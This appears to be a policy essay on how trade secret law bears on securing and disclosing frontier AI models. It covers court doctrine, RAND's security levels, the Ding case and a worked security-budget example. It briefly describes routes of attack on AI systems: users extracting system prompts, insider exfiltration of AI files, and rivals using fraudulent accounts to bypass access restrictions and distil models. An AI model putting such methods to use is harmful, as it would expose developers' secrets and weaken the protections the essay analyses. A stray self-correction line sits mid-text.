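# How trade secret law affects the security and transparency of frontier AI models

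## What trade secret law protects and why AI developers rely on it

A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable measures to keep secret. The formula for Coca-Cola is the standard example. The owner files no application, and the right has no fixed term, but once the owner publishes the information, anyone may use it. A patent, by contrast, requires the inventor to publish a description of the invention that is clear enough for a skilled person to make it. In return, the inventor can stop everyone else from using it for about twenty years, including people who came up with it independently.

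Anthropic, Google and OpenAI build frontier models, meaning AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time, and they mostly keep the core of that work secret. They sell access to their best models over the internet but don't share the weights, which are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Training starts from a network of more or less random numbers. The developer runs huge quantities of text and other data through it, and after each batch a program adjusts the numbers slightly in the direction that would have improved the model's predictions. The finished weights are stored in a file, and anyone who copies it can run the model without having paid for the training. Producing that file takes know-how about which data to use and in what proportions, how to lay out the network, what to reward in the later stages when the model practises tasks, and how to keep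 many thousands of chips working on one job for weeks.

Publishing a trade secret ends its legal protection, so the owner has a reason to guard the information and a reason not to discuss it. Outsiders have a much greater stake in both when the secret concerns a frontier model rather than a soft drink, because a thief could put stolen weights to dangerous use, and the developer may know things about the model's risks that regulators and other researchers do not.

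### What counts as a trade secret

Until 2016, an American company usually had to rely on state law to sue over a stolen secret. Nearly every state had adopted some version of the Uniform Trade Secrets Act (UTSA), a model statute from 1979. Congress borrowed most of the UTSA's wording for the 2016 Defend Trade Secrets Act (DTSA), which lets owners sue in federal court when the secret relates to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce. Owners now commonly sue under both state and federal law. The federal definition, in the U.S. Code (2021), covers almost any business, scientific or technical information, however it is stored, so the parties tend to dispute whether the information was secret, whether it had value and what precautions the owner took.

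Trade secret law requires only relative secrecy. The information must not be generally known to people who could profit from it, or easy for them to work out by proper means. The owner can still share it with employees, suppliers and licensees who owe a duty of confidence.

The owner must also have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret. In *The Surprising Virtues of Treating Trade Secrets as IP Rights* (2008), Mark Lemley notes that courts require some precautions but don't require them to be completely effective, and that courts disagree about the requirement's purpose. Some treat precautions as evidence that the secret was worth suing over. Others reason that if the owner took care, a rival who has the information probably got it wrongfully. Neither rationale depends on how much a theft would harm third parties, which is the main reason people outside the company worry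 about the theft of frontier weights.

Finally, the information must have actual or potential economic value because it is secret. Hrdy and Lemley (2021) argue in *Abandoning Trade Secrets* that a company can stop meeting this condition, and so lose its trade secret right, while the information is still secret. This can happen because the information has become obsolete or because the company has left the market and no longer draws any value from it. Lawyers often assume instead that the right lasts until the secret leaks. Developers retire models every few months. A claim to the old weights probably survives if they would still save a rival money, but it may not if nobody would pay for them, even if the old model could still help someone do harm.

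### Misappropriation and remedies

A trade secret owner can sue people for misappropriating the secret, but not merely for using the same information. Misappropriation means acquiring, using or disclosing a secret by improper means or in breach of a duty of confidence. Improper means include theft, bribery, deception, breach of a duty of secrecy, and espionage. Under the DTSA, reverse engineering and independent discovery are not improper means.

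The line between proper and improper ways of learning a secret is unclear in places. In a 1970 case, *du Pont v. Christopher*, two photographers flew over a chemical plant that du Pont was still building, when its exposed layout revealed a secret process. They broke no law by flying there or taking pictures, but a federal appeals court held that they had misappropriated the secret. Lemley doubts that a court today would rule the same way against someone who looked at satellite images of the plant.

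Trade secret law also applies to people who have not signed an agreement. This is its main advantage over a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which binds only its parties. A hacker who steals a secret is liable, and so is a company that receives a secret knowing that it was disclosed by accident or mistake, or obtained through someone else's wrongdoing.

An owner who wins under the DTSA can get an order to stop using the secret, plus damages for its own losses and for whatever further profit the defendant made, or else a reasonable royalty. For wilful and malicious misappropriation the court can add up to twice the damages, and legal fees. In extraordinary circumstances a judge can have property seized before the defendant hears of the case. The owner has three years to sue, counted from when it discovered the misappropriation or should have. There are criminal penalties too. The chapter that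 houses the Act, reproduced in WIPO's *United States Code, Title 18, Part I, Chapter 90* (2016), makes theft of trade secrets a federal crime, and has a separate offence of economic espionage for theft that benefits a foreign government. (WIPO is the World Intellectual Property Organization, a United Nations agency.)

Nearly all of this protection applies after a theft, and only against defendants a court can reach. A judge can order a competitor in California to delete a set of weights and punish the company if it keeps a copy, but that order has no effect on a copy held by a foreign intelligence service. If the thief posts the file online, the owner may lose trade secret protection altogether. Nevada tried to soften that result with a statute, cited by Lemley, that treats information released on the internet as still secret if the owner gets it taken down within a reasonable time. This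 might work for a customer list, but thousands of people would download the weights of a famous model on the first day, so the weights would no longer be secret in practice even though the law still treated them as secret.

The European Union's Trade Secrets Directive, also of 2016, uses nearly the same definition, requiring secrecy, commercial value because of that secrecy, and reasonable steps to keep the information secret. Most of the differences are in other provisions. The Directive covers civil claims and leaves criminal penalties to the member states. It does not provide for multiplied damages, and it lets member states allow up to six years for claims. It treats reverse engineering of a lawfully obtained product as legitimate unless a valid duty, such as a contract term, forbids it. Its exception for people who reveal misconduct to protect the general public interest is broader on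 its face than the DTSA's immunity for confidential reports to officials and lawyers. It also lets owners act against "infringing goods" that benefit significantly from a stolen secret, but it is unclear whether a model that customers use only over the internet counts as goods.

### Five things a developer might want to protect

A model's weights fit the definition of a trade secret well if the developer runs the model on computers it controls, because users then see only the model's answers. A rival can train its own model on those answers to give it similar abilities, which is called distillation, but the rival's model will have different weights. The weights are valuable because anyone who copies them avoids the whole cost of training. A developer that releases a model's weights for anyone to download gives up the secret in those weights, but it can still keep the training recipe confidential,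 and some developers do.

The recipe for training a frontier model is harder to protect as a trade secret. Much of what goes into a training run has appeared in published papers, and those parts can no longer be secret. A combination of public techniques can still qualify if the combination itself is not generally known, but the owner must then say exactly what the secret consists of, which tends to narrow broad claims. The people who worked on the recipe also remember parts of it, and this does not necessarily end its protection. *23.16 Trade Secret*, a model jury instruction from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, states that facts an employee has merely memorised may be trade secrets, but distinguishes them from the employee's personal skills. That distinction is hard to draw for machine learning researchers, because much of their skill is knowing what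 tends to work.

A record of failed experiments is a fairly strong candidate for trade secret protection. Lawyers call such information negative know-how, and Lemley gives it as an example of something trade secret law protects and patent law cannot. The older American definition, from a 1939 summary of the law called the Restatement of Torts, covered information "used in one's business", which fits failed experiments poorly. The UTSA and the DTSA dropped that phrase and allow the information's value to be potential. Records of failures are valuable because a rival who knows which training runs failed can spend its computing budget on something else. Misuse is hard to prove, though, because people use negative know-how by not trying things, which leaves very little evidence.

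A system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a developer places before the user's first message to guide the model's behavior. It probably has the weakest claim to trade secret protection of the five. Users regularly get models to reveal their prompts, and a text that any customer can extract in a few minutes looks readily ascertainable. The answer may depend on whether extracting a prompt this way counts as reverse engineering or as deception. Some developers have published system prompts themselves, so those versions can't be trade secrets.

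The hard case is a method for testing safety, such as a set of questions that probes whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, with a procedure for scoring the answers. An unpublished method is secret and may have cost a lot to build. A competitor could save money by taking it, and the definition covers that sort of value. But developers also have reasons for secrecy that fit the definition less well. They may want to keep the questions out of future training data, where they would spoil the test, or keep dangerous details away from the public. Those are good reasons, but they have little to do with a competitor's advantage. The method's findings fit the definition even less well. A result showing that a model fails a test could embarrass its developer and drive away customers, but it is doubtful that embarrassment counts as value that another company could obtain by using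 the information. A finding that also reveals how the developer trained the model would be more likely to qualify.

### Why patents and copyright fit badly

A patent can cover a process, a machine, a manufactured article or a composition of matter. Model weights are a list of numbers, which fits none of these categories. A developer could try to claim a computer running a model with particular weights, but the application would have to disclose them, and a rival's model with slightly different weights would fall outside the claim.

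Training methods are processes, so in principle they are easier to patent. Google holds US patents on the attention-based network design behind modern language models. But in *Recentive Analytics v. Fox* (2025), the appeals court that hears patent cases ruled that applying generic machine learning to a new kind of data is not patentable, so an applicant has to show an improvement in the machine learning itself. The practical obstacles of timing and detection seem to me larger than in most industries, and they matter more than these legal limits.

 

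Correction: that last sentence came out garbled, and should read "The practical obstacles, timing and detection, matter more."

Patent offices publish applications after eighteen months, and Lemley put the wait for a decision at perhaps four years, which makes patents useless in practice for fast-moving industries. A training recipe may be out of date before the patent is granted. A bigger problem is detecting infringement, since a rival would use the patented method inside its own data centre and little in the finished model would show it. The developer would have disclosed its recipe in exchange for a right it could seldom enforce. Patent litigation also costs more. In a 2007 survey that Lemley cites, each side spent a median of $5 million through trial in a large patent case, against $1.75 million in a large trade secret case. Secrecy has its own risk, since a second inventor who patents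 the same method can sometimes sue the first, although Congress has given earlier commercial users a defence.

Copyright does not cover methods (US law excludes any idea, process or method of operation), so a rival may read a description of a training technique and use it. Whether copyright covers weights is unsettled. The argument in favour is that people chose the data, the network and the training objectives, and that the weights file works as part of a computer program, which copyright protects. The argument against is that an automated procedure, not a person, sets each number, and US copyright requires a human author. A developer that relied on copyright alone to sue over copied weights could not be confident of winning. Europe has a separate right for databases, but the EU's top court held in 2004 that money spent creating data, rather than collecting it, does not count towards that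 right, and weights look like created data.

Developers may rely more on secrecy as models take over more of the work. Copyright may not protect code that a model wrote without much human direction, and US patent law requires a human inventor. The definition of a trade secret requires an owner but not a human creator. Anthropic filed its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on October 26, 2026, ahead of its share sale. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes the prospectus as warning that the company's models write "a large and growing share of our code" and increasingly perform its research.

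### The case for trade secret law

The best-known defence of trade secret law is the Supreme Court's 1974 decision in *Kewanee Oil Co. v. Bicron Corp.*, whose opinions WIPO reprints. In 1949, Kewanee's Harshaw division began research on synthetic crystals for detecting radiation. It spent more than $1 million, and by 1966 it could grow a 17-inch crystal, which nobody had done before. Some of its employees left for Bicron, a new competitor that started in August 1969 and had its own 17-inch crystal by the following April. The trial court barred the former employees from using 20 of the 40 trade secrets that Harshaw claimed. An appeals court threw out the order because it found that Ohio's trade secret law conflicted with federal patent law. It reasoned that inventors would have little reason to seek a patent, which requires them to publish their invention, if a state protected the invention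 without publication.

The Supreme Court saw no conflict between state trade secret law and federal patent law. In the Court's opinion, Chief Justice Burger predicted that if the states stopped protecting secrets, firms would spend more on security, confine each secret to a few people, and pay those people enough to keep them loyal. Small companies would suffer most, and research would fragment. Owners would also stop licensing their processes to manufacturers they could not legally bind to secrecy, and so would "hoard rather than disseminate knowledge". Burger saw little threat to the patent bargain, because he thought hardly anyone with a patentable invention would choose trade secret protection, which he likened to a sieve compared with the barrier of a patent. Even if an inventor did choose secrecy, he thought others would probably make the same discovery before long.

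Justice Marshall agreed with the result but not with that forecast. He wrote that an inventor who means to use an invention rather than license it is plainly better off with protection that has no time limit than with a 17-year monopoly (the patent term at the time), and that some inventions would stay hidden as a result. Frontier developers, who run their own models and sell the output, look much more like the inventor Marshall described than the one Burger described. Justice Douglas, dissenting with Justice Brennan, objected that Harshaw had obtained a permanent injunction without disclosing anything, even though Congress had based the patent system on the belief that open work produces more innovation than secret work.

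Lemley turned Burger's predictions into a general theory, with the paradoxical claim that trade secret law reduces secrecy. He first argues that legal protection substitutes for security measures. Du Pont did not need to put a temporary roof over its unfinished plant, which the court said would have been an enormous expense, because the law already protected it. Without legal protection, a firm must pay to guard every secret, but with it, the firm pays for a lawsuit only when someone takes a secret. Lemley's evidence includes Robert Sherwood's 1990 study of Mexico and Brazil, where legal protection was weak. Companies there built walls, hired armed guards, avoided outside contractors, and gave jobs to relatives over better-qualified strangers.

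That evidence is suggestive at best, because courts in both countries were unreliable for several reasons, and it is hard to say how much of the behaviour trade secret law would have changed. A footnote in Lemley's own article adds that where one fence protects many secrets, the fence may be cheaper than the lawsuits. Model weights are close to that case, since a single well-guarded system can hold all of a company's most valuable files. Spending less on security also benefits society only if the spending was wasteful. Du Pont bore the loss from the theft of its secrets, and damages could compensate it. If stolen weights help someone carry out an attack, much of the loss falls on people who have no claim under trade secret law, and a developer that relies on the courts instead of security saves money by putting those people at risk. The duty to take reasonable measures limits this effect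 by setting some minimum level of security, but which effect is larger is an empirical question.

The second part of the argument is that trade secret law makes secrets easier to share. The economist Kenneth Arrow described the difficulty in 1962. A buyer cannot judge whether a secret idea is worth the price without hearing it, and after hearing it has no reason to pay. A nondisclosure agreement (NDA) signed beforehand would help, but buyers often refuse to sign one before they know what it covers, and venture capitalists are notorious for this. Trade secret law reduces the owner's risk in talking to investors, contractors and possible partners, because courts can infer a duty of confidence from the circumstances even without an NDA.

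Robert Bone thought that ordinary contract and tort law could do most of this without a separate law of trade secrets, and that rewarding secrecy by law would slow innovation. Lemley replied that Bone was making the wrong comparison, because these firms would be more secretive without the law. If Lemley is right, stronger protection should make a developer more willing to show its weights, methods and test results to an outside evaluator who owes it a duty of confidence. The theory gives no similar reason to expect publication, because the disclosure it predicts is mostly to people whom the owner can sue.

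## How much security the law asks for, and how much a frontier model needs

The US Defend Trade Secrets Act requires owners to take "reasonable measures" to protect a secret but does not list them. Judges and juries decide what was reasonable for a particular company, and they do so only after somebody has taken the secret. No agency inspects the company's precautions in advance. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive is no more specific. A large company can meet this standard fairly easily, but doing so does little to stop the most capable attackers who might want a frontier model.

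### What courts accept as reasonable measures

The du Pont case, about aerial photographs of an unroofed plant, is the usual authority on which precautions an owner may omit. The appeals court's opinion, which WIPO reprints, said an owner might have to put up ordinary fences and roofs. But the court would not require "an impenetrable fortress", or protection against "the unanticipated, the undetectable, or the unpreventable methods of espionage now available".

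The judges were deciding only whether du Pont would have a valid claim if its account was true, so they never tested its precautions against evidence. Their reasoning still matters for AI because a foreign intelligence service that wants a model's weights may use software flaws that nobody else has discovered, or read the faint signals that equipment gives off. An owner that failed to stop such methods would probably keep its trade secret rights. As researchers publish catalogues of attacks, developers may find it harder to argue that a method in a well-known report was unanticipated, though they could still argue that it was unpreventable.

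*Rockwell Graphic Systems v. DEV Industries* (1991), also in WIPO's collection, involved a company that was somewhat careless with its drawings. Rockwell made newspaper printing presses and kept the drawings for replacement parts in a vault, inside a building that only authorised employees could enter. Its 200 engineers signed confidentiality agreements and had to sign drawings out, but they could make copies, and so could the outside machine shops that made many of the parts. The shops had agreed to return the drawings, but Rockwell didn't enforce this, and it let shops that had lost the bidding keep theirs. Tens of thousands of copies were in circulation outside the vault. Two former employees went to work for DEV, a competitor, and DEV turned out to have 100 of Rockwell's drawings. A guard had once caught one of the two men carrying drawings out of Rockwell's plant.

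The trial judge threw the case out because Rockwell's efforts looked perfunctory, but the appeals court reinstated it, which allowed Rockwell to put its vault and its agreements before a jury. Judge Richard Posner wrote that reasonableness depends on balancing costs, including lost productivity, against benefits. If Rockwell had banned copying, its engineers would have had to share a single drawing, and it might have had to stop using outside machine shops. "Perfect security is not optimum security", he wrote. He added that a judge should settle the question without a trial only in an extreme case, because weighing the costs and benefits requires people who know the industry.

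Posner's test weighs what extra security would cost the owner against what it would save the owner. He had no reason to consider harm to anyone else, because nobody else stood to be hurt if a competitor learned to make parts for printing presses. A court that applied the same test to stolen weights could find a developer's precautions reasonable even if the theft put the public in serious danger. His reliance on people who know the industry also ties the standard to what other companies do. If most frontier developers tightened their security, one that did not might find it harder to argue that its own measures were reasonable.

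Owners do lose on this point, mostly when they have done very little to protect their secrets. HuffPost's *Trade Secrets May Be Lost* recounts *Fail-Safe v. A.O. Smith* (2012), in which Posner's court rejected the claim of a company that had taken no protective measures. In *Yellowfin Yachts v. Barker Boatworks* (2018), another appeals court ruled against a boat builder that had encouraged an employee to keep customer information on his own phone and laptop, although he had refused to sign a confidentiality agreement. In *Abrasic 90 v. Weldcote Metals* (2019), a federal judge in Chicago denied protection to a seller of grinding wheels. *Even if secret, information will not qualify as a trade secret* (Steinmeyer, 2019) concludes from the case that even sensitive and valuable information does not qualify if its owner took too few steps to guard it. A National Law Review article on the ruling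 lists precautions that include sharing information on a need-to-know basis and labelling documents as confidential.

A company that has done most of the following will usually get its case to a jury:

- It had employees, contractors and business partners sign confidentiality agreements before they saw the secret.
- It limited access to people who needed the information for their work, using passwords, locks or badges.
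- It marked sensitive documents as confidential.
- It told staff what they had to keep secret, in a written policy and in training.
- It asked departing employees to return or delete what they held, and acted when it discovered a breach.

No court requires every item, and Rockwell neglected some of them. Courts give contracts and labels a lot of weight because they create a duty of confidence and show that the recipient knew about it. But they don't stop a hacker in another country, who has signed nothing and can use the word "confidential" at the top of a file to find it.

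### RAND's five security levels

For its report *Securing AI Model Weights*, the American research organisation RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them staff at frontier AI companies. It listed 38 ways to steal weights and estimated how feasible each would be for five classes of attacker. It then defined five security levels, each of which should stop one class of attacker and every weaker class. A second RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), applies the same levels to training know-how and restates the resources that each class could put into a single operation.

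| Level | Attackers it should stop | Resources for one operation | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login, access controls, basic staff training |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers, logs of sensitive activity, outside security reviews |
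| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million (insiders have less money but more access) | Interfaces that make copying hard, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
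| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Stored weights on a network with no outside connection, eight independent layers |

A company that did only what courts usually expect would be at about RAND's level 1, or level 2 if it applied ordinary security practice thoroughly. The comparison is rough, because RAND's levels consist mostly of technical and organisational controls, while courts give much weight to contracts. Level 2 should stop a capable freelance hacker who is trying many companies at once, but it is not meant to stop insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a company at that level.

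At level 3 the measures start to change how people work. RAND wants far fewer employees to have access to the weights, and wants that access to go through software that lets them use the model but makes the weights hard to copy. Some of the experts thought a company could not secure its weights unless it cut the number of authorised people to the low tens. Others thought such a cut was unnecessary or unworkable.

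The size of the weights helps the defender. RAND puts the weights of frontier models in the terabytes, so limiting how fast data can leave the building could make a theft slow enough to notice. A two-terabyte file leaving at one megabyte per second would take about 23 days. The experts were split on this measure too. Some thought it would be highly effective and barely affect legitimate users, while others disagreed on both points.

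In 2024, RAND described level 5 as "currently not possible" and expected that developers would need help from the national security community to reach it. People are still working out what it would involve. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, from 2026, is a first attempt at a detailed standard. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has published a proposal from the researchers behind RAND's 2024 report for a national effort to reach level 5.

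The levels are expert judgements, and the experts disagreed deeply about the top of the scale. A few thought the level 3 measures would be enough against everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Public evidence cannot resolve this disagreement, because many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Even a good defence can fail against repeated attempts. The leading states can each mount more than 100 operations a year of the kind level 4 addresses. If a defence stops 95% of attempts, there is still about a 64% chance that at least one of twenty independent attempts will succeed.

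Training know-how is harder to protect than weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that it exists on laptops, in documents and in researchers' heads, and that someone can pass on a valuable idea in a brief conversation. Their experts worried most about leaks through people, including careless talk at conferences. Levels 1 and 2 match normal industry practice, but at level 4 staff would face restrictions on foreign travel, have to report relationships, and be searched when leaving work. At level 5 they might have to live on site. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that a company might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its know-how at level 2. Trade secret law is probably more useful for know-how than for weights, because the people who have the know-how are mostly employees who have signed agreements and live where a court can reach them.

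### What developers have promised

Developers have borrowed from this scale in their safety frameworks, which explain how they test for and manage severe risks. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework recommends RAND level 2 for a model that could give serious help with a biological or cyber attack, level 3 for one that could greatly speed up AI research, and level 4 for one that could automate that research. Google addresses these recommendations to the whole field, reasoning that one developer's security achieves little if others leave similar models exposed.

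Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 security standard when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The standard aims to stop criminal groups, corporate spies and most insiders. It does not cover states that target the company specifically or insiders with unusually broad access. It therefore roughly matches RAND's level 3, except that level 3 also covers those insiders. OpenAI's 2025 framework also requires stronger security for more dangerous models, but it does not use RAND's numbered levels.

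These commitments go well beyond what a trade secret court would demand. But the companies wrote them and can revise them, and the stricter tiers apply only once a model reaches the relevant capability. Practice may also lag behind the commitments. In *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, the speaker said that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' laptops. A company that did this would fall short of level 2.

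### The theft from Google

When Linwei Ding, a software engineer, stole trade secrets from Google, the company had nearly all the security measures courts usually look for and a good deal more. The Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) describes guards, cameras, badge readers, two-factor login and logs of file transfers. A data loss prevention system monitored certain transfers out of the network. Only employees whose jobs related to the most sensitive files could open them, and Google automatically limited network access for staff who travelled to China. Ding had signed an employment agreement and a code of conduct that required him to keep the company's secrets. Prosecutors called all this "reasonable measures", because information is legally a trade secret only if its owner has taken such measures to keep it secret.

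Ding worked on software that helped chips run AI jobs efficiently, so he had permission to read the files he took. From May 2022 to May 2023 he copied material from them into the Notes application on his company laptop, turned the notes into PDFs, and uploaded the PDFs to a personal Google Cloud account. The more than 1,000 files he took this way described Google's own AI chips, the machines that house them, a custom networking card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. He is not accused of taking any model's weights, and a weights file of several terabytes would have been much harder to copy out through a note-taking program.

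Meanwhile a Chinese start-up had offered Ding the job of chief technology officer, and by May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan. He did not tell Google about either company. One Zhisuan document included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it", referring to Google's computing platform.

Google noticed nothing until December 2, 2023, when Ding uploaded more files during a trip to China. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Ding then booked a one-way flight to Beijing and resigned. Around December 29, Google learned that he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. It locked his laptop, searched the logs of his network activity, and only then found the year of earlier uploads. Security footage showed that a colleague had been scanning Ding's badge at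 the office door while he was abroad.

So Google had recorded the evidence but took about nineteen months to look at it. Tighter controls of the same kind might have stopped Ding, whose method began with copy and paste. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include clipboard and screen-capture restrictions in level 3, the first level meant to stop insiders.

A jury convicted Ding on all fourteen counts in January 2026 after deliberating for three hours, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). Seven counts were for theft of trade secrets and seven for economic espionage, which requires intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions. He found no sign that Ding meant to give secrets to Chinese officials, and thought the evidence showed only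 "an intent to make money off the Chinese government", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). He upheld the theft convictions but called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

Each theft count carried up to ten years in prison. On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year less one day in prison, two years of supervised release, nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan and four entities linked to MiraclePlus, the Beijing investment firm that had backed Zhisuan.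 VOA Chinese's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) reported that Americans may no longer buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds.

This was a favourable case for trade secret law. Google identified the thief, he was still in the United States, and the FBI seized his devices before he could board his flight. Google could sue him for damages but could collect only what he and his start-up own.

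### A worked example of a security budget

A simple model with invented numbers shows how these legal rules could affect a developer's security spending. Suppose the developer spends s million dollars a year on security, and the chance that its weights are stolen that year is 0.2 × exp(−s/50). With no spending the chance is 20%, and every extra $50 million cuts the remaining chance by about 63%. A theft would cost the developer $1 billion.

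The firm wants to minimise its security spending, s, plus its expected loss. If L is the loss it expects to bear from a theft, and s and L are in millions of dollars, the total is s + 0.2 × exp(−s/50) × L. This is lowest when the last million spent on security reduces expected losses by a million, so s = 50 × ln(L/250). For a loss of $1 billion, s is 50 × ln 4, or about $69 million.

| Losses that count | Best annual spending | Chance of theft |
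|---|---|---|
| The firm's full $1 billion | $69 million | 5% |
| Half of that, because lawsuits recover the rest | $35 million | 10% |
| The same, but the firm can recover only if it spends at least $40 million | $40 million | 9% |
| The firm's $1 billion and $4 billion of harm to other people | $150 million | 1% |

In the second row, the firm substitutes legal protection for security, as Lemley predicted. Its total expected cost falls from $119 million a year to $85 million, but the expected harm to other people doubles from $200 million a year to $400 million. The third row adds the reasonable-measures rule, which reverses only a little of that increase in harm.

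Courts could get the firm to spend more on security by requiring more before they would hear a claim, but only up to about $108 million. Above that, the right to sue would not be worth the extra spending, and the firm would do better to give it up and go back to spending $69 million.

The most important assumption is the harm to other people. Without it, a firm that gets no help from the courts would choose the best security budget on its own. That budget doesn't depend much on the exact size of the loss, since each doubling of the loss adds about $35 million. The best budget is still about $139 million if only the $4 billion of harm to others is counted. One could argue for leaving out the firm's own $1 billion loss in this way because some of it is a rival's gain.

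The second row also depends on the firm being able to find the thief, sue and collect damages. That is least plausible for the attackers behind levels 4 and 5. US law gives foreign states immunity from most civil suits, and even criminal cases against state-owned companies can fail. Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* describes the prosecution of the Pangang companies, a Chinese state-owned group that disputed for years whether the US government had properly served it with a summons. The Justice Department has now dropped the case permanently.

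If only one theft in five came from somebody the firm could usefully sue, and the firm recovered half its loss in those cases, its best security budget would be about $64 million. The law would then barely weaken the incentive to spend on security, and the $40 million requirement would have no effect because the firm would already exceed it. The gap between $64 million and $150 million would remain. For theft by states, the main problem is that the developer doesn't bear most of the harm, and trade secret law does little to make this better or worse.

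The results also depend on the assumed effect of security spending. If protection against a state cost four times as much, so that $200 million achieved what $50 million does in the example, the firm would do best to spend nothing, while the best budget for society would rise to about $322 million. The smooth curve also overstates the value of partial efforts. RAND stresses that strength in one area does not make up for weakness in another, so a company could spend a great deal on its network and still lose its weights to a bribed employee.

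The example leaves out deterrence, a real benefit of trade secret law. Suppose fear of prosecution halved the chance of theft at every level of spending. A firm that bore its full loss would then cut its security budget from $69 million to $35 million, and the chance of theft would return to 5%. The firm would keep the whole benefit as savings. This result depends on the shape of the curve, but it is a reason not to assume that better enforcement makes the public safer.

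Real companies seldom publish their security budgets, so it is hard to establish whether they behave like this. A good test would compare similar firms before and after a change in the law, for instance by using the different years in which American states adopted the UTSA. Sherwood's evidence from Mexico and Brazil does not include such a comparison. The drop from $69 million to $35 million is therefore a theoretical prediction, and the actual drop could be anywhere from negligible to large.

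### Other reasons to spend more

For the most part, the legal minimum matters little to developers, because they have better reasons to protect their models. In the example, the firm spends $69 million even with no legal requirement, because the weights are worth a lot to it. Google's controls went far beyond Rockwell's vault, and Google probably didn't choose them with a trade secret trial in mind.

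Customers also push developers to improve security. Large companies often ask for independent security audits before they buy software, and governments ask for more. RAND's level 3 includes a federal standard for contractors that handle sensitive government information, and level 4 includes the strictest tier of FedRAMP, the US government's approval scheme for cloud services. So a developer that wants government contracts has a commercial reason to adopt some of RAND's recommendations.

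The EU's AI Act also requires an adequate level of cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models and the infrastructure they run on. A 2025 California law, SB 53, makes large frontier developers publish how they protect unreleased weights from theft. Neither law specifies a RAND level, so each company still has a lot of room to decide what is adequate.

These pressures do less to make developers defend against the most capable attackers. Customers mostly want to know that their own data is safe, and a thief can copy a model's weights without touching that data. A model may also lose its commercial value well before it stops being useful for an attack. The higher security levels slow down research, so a developer that adopts them when its competitors don't risks falling behind.

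Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that their experts generally agreed that strong security was needed and would be costly, but disagreed about whether the benefits were worth the cost for a particular organisation. A company that decides by looking at its own losses will tend to invest too little in security, and it may not be able to correct the mistake quickly. The isolated buildings, vetted staff and separate supply chains of level 5 can take years to put in place, so a developer that waits until its model is dangerous enough to need them will have started too late.

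## Protecting a model that anyone can query

Strong security around the weights does not stop distillation, because a competitor can distill a model without a break-in or a disloyal employee. It needs only an account and enough of the model's answers to train on.

Developers routinely use distillation to train small, cheap models to reproduce the outputs of their own large ones, as Tishler explains in *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* (2026). The legal dispute is about doing this with somebody else's model. In 2023 a Stanford group spent less than $600 training a small Meta model on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model, and the result followed simple instructions about as well as the OpenAI model did. Later experiments showed that such imitations copied the original's style much better than its knowledge. Copying a frontier model's harder skills probably takes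 far more answers, and there is little public evidence on how much ability carries over.

Copying can still save a lot of money. Tishler reports that GPT-5 cost more than $2 billion to develop, while DeepSeek's R1, which OpenAI says relied partly on its models' outputs, took about $6 million of computing to train. The smaller figure leaves out salaries and failed experiments, so the figures aren't comparable, but the saving could be large even if the true gap were much narrower.

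Trade secret law generally lets people study a product they obtained lawfully. Sprankling, in *Trade Secrets in the Artificial Intelligence Era*, notes that anyone who reverse engineers a secret in effect becomes a co-owner of it. Even the formula for Coca-Cola is open to reverse engineering. *Will AI Upend IP?* (2026), an article by lawyers at Weil, Gotshal & Manges, describes a YouTuber who spent a year on the problem with borrowed laboratory equipment and produced a "chemically identical" recipe.

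The YouTuber needed a year of hard laboratory work, so that success would not by itself excuse an employee who had stolen the formula beforehand. But if a skilled person could work out the information without much difficulty, it is "readily ascertainable", and the owner has no trade secret to enforce against anybody, including a thief. A developer that sues over distillation has to worry about both rules.

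### The distillation campaigns disclosed in 2026

In February 2026, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that employees of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had bypassed OpenAI's access restrictions and automatically collected outputs to train a competing model. According to Tishler's summary, Anthropic named DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, and published counts of roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. The accounts were used to target Claude's abilities in reasoning, coding and working as an agent.

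That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy but genuine customer could easily reach. The scale becomes obvious only when the developer links the accounts.

In April the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy accused China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. The accusation gives developers no new right to sue. A law signed in January 2023 requires the president to sanction foreigners responsible for significant theft of American trade secrets, but it does not cover distillation if distillation is lawful reverse engineering.

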